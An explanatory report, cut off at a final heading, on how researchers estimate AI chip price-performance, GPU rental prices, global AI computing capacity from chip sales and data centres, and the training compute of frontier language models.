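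Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speed and purchase prices in 2024 dollars. This makes old and new chips easy to compare, but companies now mostly train AI at lower precision, so the chart can understate what they get for their money. Epoch AI has also calculated a price per GPU by dividing the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. This is closer to what a data centre pays because it includes the equipment the chips need to run.

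The measured trend also depends on which chips are included. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs and every 2.07 years among GPUs for machine learning, or about 33% and 40% a year. Among the 33 chips compared on this measure in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a graphics card for gamers, had the best value. A card like that can rank first without much effect on what AI companies pay. Weighting chips by sales avoids this problem.

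| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits, weighted by spending, 2025 dollars | 49% |
| Same, without inflation adjustment | Speed × bits, weighted by spending | 45% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed, launch prices | 41% |
| Same | 32-bit speed, launch prices | 31% |
| Same | Memory bandwidth, launch prices | 8% |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | Machine-learning GPUs | 40% |
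| Same | All GPUs | 33% |

Epoch AI's earlier estimate was about 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*), which is below the new interval of 36% to 66%. This doesn't show that either calculation was wrong, because the interval doesn't account for different choices of chips, weights, prices or performance measure. Epoch AI's dashboard now shows 49%, but the two estimates use different definitions, so the higher figure isn't evidence that chip progress has sped up.

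### Rental prices

Many AI developers rent their chips, and rents can rise even when price-performance improves. An hourly rent has to cover the chip, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit, and it also depends on demand for the chip.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks GPU rental prices by surveying more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers each month. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore bought 28% less computing on the same chip in March than in October.

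SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents for older chips to a surge in demand and a jump in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or drop new projects. Many people in the industry had expected those rents to fall because Blackwell chips offered cheaper computing. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and covers only chip prices, so it would miss much of an increase in the price of whole servers.

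SemiAnalysis publishes monthly price ranges alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The middle of the range for one-year H100 contracts was about $3.05 in the first half of 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.40 in April 2026, the last month listed. The computing an H100 renter got per dollar rose about 26% a year between early 2023 and October 2025. If the period ends in April 2026 instead, the rate is only about 8%, because a shortage raised prices over the last six months.

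Other measures suggest that rental prices were still high, and in some cases rising, in late 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Between May and November, the price of renting the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, at short notice rose 28%, while 12-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts 14%, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

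Rental indexes often disagree because they measure different kinds of deals. In one week, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. Large customers negotiate in private and usually sign for at least six months, so few of them pay an advertised price. Providers that rent out chips by the hour also tend to keep their prices fixed for long periods and run out of chips when demand rises.

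SemiAnalysis' own two measures gave very different results. Its one-year contract price rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but its composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite combines survey results with prices from many cloud providers, gives the largest clouds more weight, and phases in new survey results gradually. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so a customer might not have been able to rent one at the going rate.

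Rental prices for computing power are even harder to compare in China. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) cites an analyst at the company behind the index, who described a market with inconsistent hardware, scattered deals, opaque prices and no standard way to quote them.

A rental index helps estimate what a developer pays today, but it is a poor guide to how quickly chips improve, because a shortage can raise the rental price of a chip whose performance hasn't changed.

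### Quality adjustment in official prices

Government statisticians have faced a similar problem with computers for decades. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, a good price index should show a large fall in price. *Digital Economy Measurement* (Byrne, 2024) describes two ways to do this. A matched-model index follows the price of the same model over time, so it needs detailed data and must add new models quickly. A hedonic index estimates how much each feature contributes to the price and adjusts for changes in those features, so it works only if statisticians pick the right ones.

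That condition would be hard to meet for AI chips. A price index based only on arithmetic speed would fall fast, while one that gave a lot of weight to memory bandwidth would fall much more slowly.

*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that official producer and import price indexes miss much of the improvement in electronics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses hedonic adjustment for 36 of the 273 basic categories in its consumer price index, but for only three narrow categories in its producer price index: computers, microprocessors and broadband.

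Estimates of how fast prices fell between 1997 and 2023 differ by measure, even for similar goods. Television prices fell 15.4% a year according to the consumer price measure, but only 1.7% according to a combined measure of producer and import prices. Personal computer prices fell at least 9.4% a year according to the consumer measure and 6.0% according to the combined measure.

The two kinds of index also differ because consumer prices include what shops and distributors add. But shops' profit margins rose slightly over the period, so shrinking margins can't explain why consumer prices fell faster. Atalay and colleagues also cite earlier research by Byrne and others that found the producer index for semiconductors understated price falls by more than 15 percentage points between 2000 and 2013. The Bureau later adopted hedonic adjustment for microprocessors, partly in response.

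This evidence is indirect, and none of it is about AI chips specifically, but it suggests that official indexes are a weak check on the estimates from Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls about 33% a year, far more than the 6.0% fall in the producer and import measure for personal computers. The choice of index can also change the apparent growth of AI investment. If spending on chips doubled in a year, the quantity of computing bought would rise about 2.1-fold if prices fell 6%, but about threefold if they fell 33%.

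Researchers agree that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by tens of per cent a year over long periods, but they disagree on the exact rate. After ten years, a dollar buys 14 times as much computing if growth is 30% a year and 54 times as much if it is 49%. Trends over short periods are even less reliable. A single Epoch AI series shows almost no growth if it ends in mid-2024 and a doubling every year if it starts then.

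## Chips sold and data centres built

Researchers estimate the number of AI chips in the world from sellers' accounts or from the data centres that house the chips, because nobody keeps a full register. Sellers' accounts give a worldwide estimate. Data centres provide a partial check on it and show where some of the chips are.

### Estimating capacity from chip sales

Epoch AI starts with what a company earns from AI chips and works towards computing capacity:

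- units of a chip = AI chip revenue × that chip's share of revenue ÷ average price
- computing capacity = Σ (units × H100-equivalents per chip)

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into computing and networking. Epoch AI uses the computing part, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and assumes hardware made up 95 to 99% of it. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI works out the mix mostly from what executives tell investors. In early 2025, for example, they said Blackwell chips had reached nearly 70% of computing revenue.

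For example, Epoch AI estimated sales of about 541,000 B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, in the third quarter of 2025. At roughly $43,000 each, they brought in $23.3 billion. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so these sales added 1.37 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.16 to 1.61 million), about 35% of all the AI computing capacity sold that quarter.

The estimated number of chips sold depends on price as much as on revenue. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from Hopper chips through October 2025, which would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive gave the revenue as $100 billion for 4 million chips, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue figure is about a quarter higher than his, but its average price is also about a fifth higher, which helps explain why the chip counts are so close.

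The evidence for other chip makers varies a lot:

| Chip maker | Main evidence | What Epoch AI has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly revenue from AI computing | Prices and product mix |
| Google | Revenue of its manufacturing partner, Broadcom | Google's share, prices and product mix |
| AMD | More than $5 billion of AI chip revenue in 2024 | Revenue in most quarters, prices and product mix |
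| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 | Timing, and numbers of other chips |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | Which analysts to believe |
| Cambricon | 117,436 chips of all kinds sold in 2025 | How many were for data centres |

Google's TPUs take the most steps to count. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that custom chips made up roughly 65 to 70% of that revenue. Meta spent about $1 billion of this, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin to get a price. With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

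Huawei's numbers are the least certain. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI favours the SemiAnalysis estimate because it is much more detailed, and suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Cambricon, another Chinese company, publishes an exact sales figure, but its chips added only about 29,000 H100-equivalents in 2025.

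The companies Epoch AI covers sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing their cumulative total to about 20 million. These figures leave out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Sales have grown quickly since 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth about 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's amount, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You).

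### Estimating capacity from buildings

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres, using satellite images and permits. In September 2026, its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A site's power capacity is a useful clue to its chip count because it limits how many chips the site can run. Epoch AI estimated that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. An H100 needs at most 700 watts, but a site must also power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling.

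To estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its power, researchers also need to know which chips it uses. Based on Epoch AI's chip data, a B300 needs about 550 watts per H100-equivalent and Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 910, so the same chip power supports about 65% more computing with B300s than with Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI says with 80% confidence that the true figure for a site should be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate.

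Amazon's Trainium2 chips provided a test of this method. In an early version of the chip database, You, Somala and Edelman (*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of them by the end of 2025. They estimated that 1.3 million were at two large sites, including New Carlisle, and guessed that these sites held about half of the total. Amazon then said it had 1.4 million.

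Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate for the two sites to about 1 million chips. If that is right, the sites held nearly three-quarters of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so the guess about their share caused more of the error than the site estimates did. A revised calculation from the same two sites gave 1.9 million chips in total, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

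The world total hardly changed. The extra 1.1 million chips amounted to about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the capacity in the database at the time.

The count of data centres can't confirm the world total in the same way, because it covers only an estimated 44% of it. That percentage also depends on an estimate of the total, which presumably comes from chip sales. The count is more useful for checking particular companies and sites.

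### What each method misses

A chip can wait months between sale and use. If total capacity sold triples every year and chips take three months to install, the capacity actually running is about 24% below the capacity sold. The growth rate calculated from sales is still correct if the delay stays the same, but too high if delays are getting longer. Satellite images help because they show whether a building is finished, though not whether it is full of working chips.

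Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, and Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years. But the 2022 chips in its database made up less than 2% of all the capacity sold by September 2025, so scrapping all of them would barely change the total. Retirement will matter more if sales growth slows.

Smuggling has little effect on the world total, because Nvidia records the revenue wherever its chips end up, but it has a larger effect on estimates for each country. Epoch AI used import data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. If some chips reach China without appearing in import data, the estimate for China is too low.

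Trade records give a hint of how much server hardware may be smuggled into China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries can also value or classify the same goods differently, or disagree about where a shipment came from.

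If the whole gap consisted of H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would amount to roughly 91,000 chips. That is less than 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but a much larger fraction of China's capacity.

The trade gap could also miss some smuggling. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electric components. If importers in China make the same false declaration, the servers won't appear in either country's server statistics. Chips also reach China by routes other than Malaysia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China, including through purchases by universities.

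Satellite images don't depend on customs forms, so they could in principle detect some smuggled chips. But they work best for very large sites, and smuggled chips may be spread across many ordinary buildings. China's largest known sites are also fairly small. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of that, or about 105,000.

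### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reported that new capacity had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Over five years, the first rate would multiply capacity by about 390, and the second would multiply new capacity by about 98.

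The January and October figures both measure growth in additions, so the gap between them can't be explained by a difference between total capacity and additions. The January headline referred to total capacity, but Epoch AI calculated the figure by fitting a trend to the capacity sold each quarter.

Most of the gap comes from the different starting dates. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and only the January figure includes that surge. Fitting a line to the January data from just the start of 2024 to September 2025 lowers the growth estimate from 3.3 to about 2.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 in October. The rest of the gap presumably comes from newer sales and revisions to older estimates.

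| Measure, from the January 2026 data | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold in a quarter | Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.9× |
| Capacity sold in a quarter | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.9× |
| Total capacity sold since 2022 | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 3.3× |

The total and the additions to it can still grow at different rates, as the last two rows show. Suppose companies add 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second and 15 in the third. In the third year, additions grow by a factor of 2.5, while the total grows by a factor of 3.1, from 7 to 22. After a surge, the total keeps growing faster than additions for a while, then its growth slows towards the same rate.

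The growth rate can be lower again when measured over an even longer period. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 per year since 2019, a period that includes several years before the surge.

It's unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

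### Checking chip sales against capital expenditure

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown about 1.7 times a year, and computing performance per dollar about 1.49 times. Multiplying the two should give the growth in new computing capacity:

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

This matches Epoch AI's figure, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because the performance-per-dollar figure comes from the same chip sales estimates. Multiplying performance per dollar by chip spending therefore gives back the performance sold, whether or not the estimates are right. Capex is the only independent input, so the check tests only whether chip spending grew as fast as capex.

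In the performance-per-dollar data, quarterly chip spending rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60.1 billion at the end of 2025, growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI's sales data include makers other than Nvidia and Google only from 2024, which slightly raises the measured growth rate. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year between the same two quarters, so new capacity grew by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

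The match with 2.5 is partly luck, because both rates on the left start in 2023, while the result they seem to confirm starts in 2024. The check works better for later years. In Epoch AI's January data, chip spending grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year from early 2024 to September 2025, much closer to the growth in capex.

Capex can grow more slowly than chip spending because it also includes other spending. If chips rose from 40% to 50% of capex in a year when capex grew 1.7-fold, chip spending would grow 2.1-fold and new capacity about 3.2-fold. The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power also rose, from 63% in early 2024 to about 71% at the end of 2025.

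Capex is more useful for limiting estimates of chip sales growth than for measuring that growth precisely. Most chip spending is part of a buyer's capex, so it can grow faster than total capex only until chips take up most of the budget. This rules out claims that chip sales will keep growing much faster than capex for many years, but it can't be used to distinguish growth of 2.5 times a year from growth of 3 times.

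### Arithmetic speed or useful work

H100-equivalents leave out memory, which matters a lot for running AI models. While a model answers a question, the chip has to keep the model and the text so far in memory and read them repeatedly. AI agents work through a task in many steps, so they can build up a lot of text. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that a system running agents can run out of memory capacity first, leaving much of its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth unused. The speed of the links between chips is the next limit.

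Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have similar arithmetic speeds, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A company that replaced each H100 with an H200 would have no more computing capacity by this count, though it could probably serve more agents at once.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip links. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used the index and found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The average H100-equivalent therefore became nearly 1.8 times as useful for agents in a year.

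This seems to conflict with Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. But their figures cover individual Nvidia chips since 2007, while the index also accounts for how chips work together. Most Blackwell chips come in racks that link 72 of them, and better links could explain much of the difference. Newer chips were also replacing older ones during that year, so 4.6 may not be a typical rate.

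Neither unit suits every purpose. Arithmetic speed is easy to look up and fits well with counts of training compute. The index is closer to what a company selling AI agents cares about, but it depends on which tasks the researchers choose and how much memory those tasks need. Both rates rely on Epoch AI's chip sales data, so an error in the chip count would affect both.

### How much computing power each developer uses

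Dividing the total among AI developers is harder than estimating it. A seller's revenue covers all of its customers but doesn't show what each one does with the chips, and an owner may rent them out. For example, Epoch AI's data on the largest sites lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns.

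OpenAI's computing capacity is among the easier ones to estimate because the company disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Google doesn't disclose how many of its chips go to Google DeepMind, and estimates of that share range from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's figure falls within that range, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which of the two has more.

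Errors in these shares don't necessarily affect the total. If Google DeepMind uses 1 million fewer H100-equivalents than an analyst thinks, other parts of Google or its customers may use 1 million more. An estimate of the world's capacity could be accurate to within 20% even if the estimate for one developer is wrong by a factor of two.

### Electricity use

Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of AI chips by multiplying the number sold by each chip's maximum power. The chips in its January data for the third quarter of 2025 would need about 2.1 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Actual use also depends on how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use. This kind of estimate is based on chip sales, so it can't be used to check sales figures independently.

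The International Energy Agency's figures cover all data centres, including those that host ordinary websites and databases. These data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 55 gigawatts on average. In November 2026, the agency projected that their annual use would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. The projection is a scenario that assumes governments' stated policies, and the agency expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold back growth.

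Doubling in five years means growth of about 16% a year, far below the growth in AI chip sales. The two rates are hard to compare, because the electricity figure includes a large amount of older, slower-growing computing, and newer chips do more work per watt. But if AI chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030, the chips would use far more electricity than the agency projects, unless their efficiency improved much faster than it has so far.

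## Compute used to train frontier models

A frontier model is one of the largest or most capable models at the time of its release, and training one can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, about twice as fast as the world's new computing capacity. The evidence for that rate is good until early 2025 but limited after that.

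### Two ways to count the operations

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. It is a good test case because Meta published the figures needed for both standard estimates of training compute.

One method counts the arithmetic that training requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Predicting each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

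The formula omits attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, leaves attention out because it usually took less than 10% of the total compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds at most about 8%.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the number of training tokens as 15.6 trillion, so the estimate is:

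6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The other method uses chips and time. Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. The H100's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta's chips averaged about 400 trillion in the main setup, a utilisation of about 41%. That gives:

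30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 × 400 × 10¹² = 4.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is 17% higher than the first. The speed of 400 trillion operations per second applies while the chips are training, but the chip-hours may also include restarts and later stages of training. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. Speed also varied from 380 to 430 trillion operations per second depending on the setup, which would put the total between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

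The second estimate partly depends on the first, because engineers usually work out utilisation by counting the operations a model needs and dividing by the time taken. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to assume a utilisation. Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50% gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes Meta's figure.

Older models show similar gaps. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) used both methods where possible. The two estimates differed by about 7% for AlexNet, an image model from 2012, and by about 40% for Neural Architecture Search, a much larger project.

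Assumed utilisation can also be wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, measured 56% of the advertised top speed on a cluster of 128 H100s, so assuming 40% would have made the compute estimate nearly 30% too low. The same chips reached 70% of the highest speed that engineers consider achievable in practice. Multiplying that 70% by the advertised top speed would make the estimate 25% too high.

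Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because it then doesn't have to assume how fully the hardware was used. But the count depends on including the right parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the active ones. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, counting them all would make the estimate eight times the correct figure.

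Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters. *UberWeb* puts the training compute of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the compute used for GPT-3, which has over twenty times as many parameters.

### Estimating undisclosed models

In 2018, OpenAI could confirm most of its estimates with the researchers who had built the models. Many leading developers now publish neither parameters nor chip-hours. Epoch AI then uses whatever evidence it can find and grades the result:

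| Grade | 90% range | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the compute, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the precision of the arithmetic |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for the hardware and training time, as with GPT-4 |

Each model gets a single confidence grade for its compute, parameters and amount of data, based on the least certain of the three. The compute estimate for a model graded "Speculative" can therefore be more certain than the grade suggests.

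Reports about hardware are often the best evidence. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ones give 5.6 × 10²⁶. This range slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the cluster size and duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

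Researchers can also estimate compute from spending. If a developer spent $100 million on a training run at $2 per H100-hour, it bought 50 million H100-hours, which is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the actual price was $3, the estimate falls by a third. A leaked budget often doesn't show which costs belong to the final run, and that uncertainty can matter more than the hourly price.

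When there is little evidence of either kind, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. It can then combine this estimate with what it knows about the developer's hardware.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can be wrong because a developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute. If its methods are three times as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve, the estimate will be about three times too high. Epoch AI reduces this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, since the estimates are derived from scores.

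The ranges for training compute can be very wide. Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its range for Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, was 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100.

### How the headline rate changed

| Published | Models included | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (OpenAI) | Selected large results since 2012 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
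| 2022 (*Compute Trends*) | Milestone systems since about 2010 | 4× | 6 months |
| 2022 (*Compute Trends*) | Very large models since late 2015 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| 2024 (Epoch AI) | Ten largest models, since 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| 2024 (Epoch AI) | Ten largest language models, since mid-2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| 2026 (Epoch AI) | Five largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

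OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered a small set of well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. It found a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned to play Go.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) collected data on 123 systems, about ten times as much as earlier work, and found much slower growth in training compute. The broader sample reduced the influence of a few extreme systems. The paper also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose training compute grew more slowly.

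AlphaGo Zero probably explains part of both results. Epoch AI found in 2024 that AlphaGo Zero and its relative AlphaGo Master used so much compute that they alone distorted the trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. A 300,000-fold increase over a little more than five years is growth of about 11.5 times a year, but if the last system alone had used a tenth as much compute, the rate would have been about 7.4 times a year.

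Epoch AI's 2024 update tripled the number of compute estimates, redefined a frontier model as any model among the ten largest by compute at its release, and left out the two AlphaGo systems. It found that the compute used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Including the AlphaGo systems lowered that factor to 3.3.

Training compute for language models grew even faster, at 9.5 times a year between 2017 and 2024, partly because these models started out much smaller than the largest models in other fields and were catching up. After they reached the frontier around mid-2020, growth slowed to about 5 times a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI summarized all of these results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

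The current growth estimate of 5 times a year has the same central value as the 2024 result for almost the same period, so it is only a small revision. It covers only language models, starts in 2020 and has a narrower interval of 4 to 6.

Epoch AI also tested the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out that month, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

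This is a weak test, because the GPT-4 estimate is labeled "Speculative" and Epoch AI had used models from those years to find the rate. With only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Its prediction for March 2023 would have ranged from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still includes the GPT-4 estimate but is much less precise.

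### Whether the trend still holds

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed the compute used to train frontier models growing 5× a year. But as of that September, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table below shows what different sizes for the largest run by late 2026 would mean for average growth since GPT-3.

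| Largest run by late 2026 | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 3.1× |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.5× |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.0× |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.0× |

If nobody has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, the growth rate has dropped below Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI's own figure would fall less than the rate in the table, because Epoch AI fits a line to many models instead of using only two. Its long-run rate could therefore stay close to 5 for some time after growth had slowed.

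GPT-5 was the first main GPT model that likely took less compute to train than its predecessor. One explanation is that developers paused increases in training compute while they built more data centres. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results in 2025 by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage that improves a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

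Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000. The run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

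You expected no new run with 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining (the main stage of training, before post-training) until 2027. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders don't have a good estimate of its training compute, which would directly test this explanation.

The other explanation is that larger runs have happened but outsiders can't see them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Even for 2023, Epoch AI's database had a compute figure for only 44 of the 70 notable base models, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025). The database can't include models that companies keep to themselves, and it adds others only when they become public, often long after training ends.

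Growth in the developers' total computing power fits this second explanation. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4 times a year. The capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Neither figure measures how much of the capacity went into a single training run.

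The size of a data centre helps show how large a training run could have been. If Anthropic had used all 700,000 H100-equivalents at its New Carlisle site for 90 days, at 40% utilisation and an H100's 16-bit speed, the run would have used about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some outside analysts put the largest 2026 runs at a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, but they also work from the size of the available clusters, so their figures depend on educated guesses about how companies used their chips.

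If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. That is slightly more than all of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, could do in 90 days under the same assumptions. A longer run and 8-bit arithmetic could each roughly double what the site could do, so a run of that size is possible. But it would have had to finish months before the model's release, when the largest sites were smaller.

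The slowdown in 2025 is therefore fairly well supported, at least for OpenAI. A return to growth in 2026 is plausible, since developers had far more chips by then, but public evidence can't show whether the largest runs have caught up with the old trend.

### What the number leaves out

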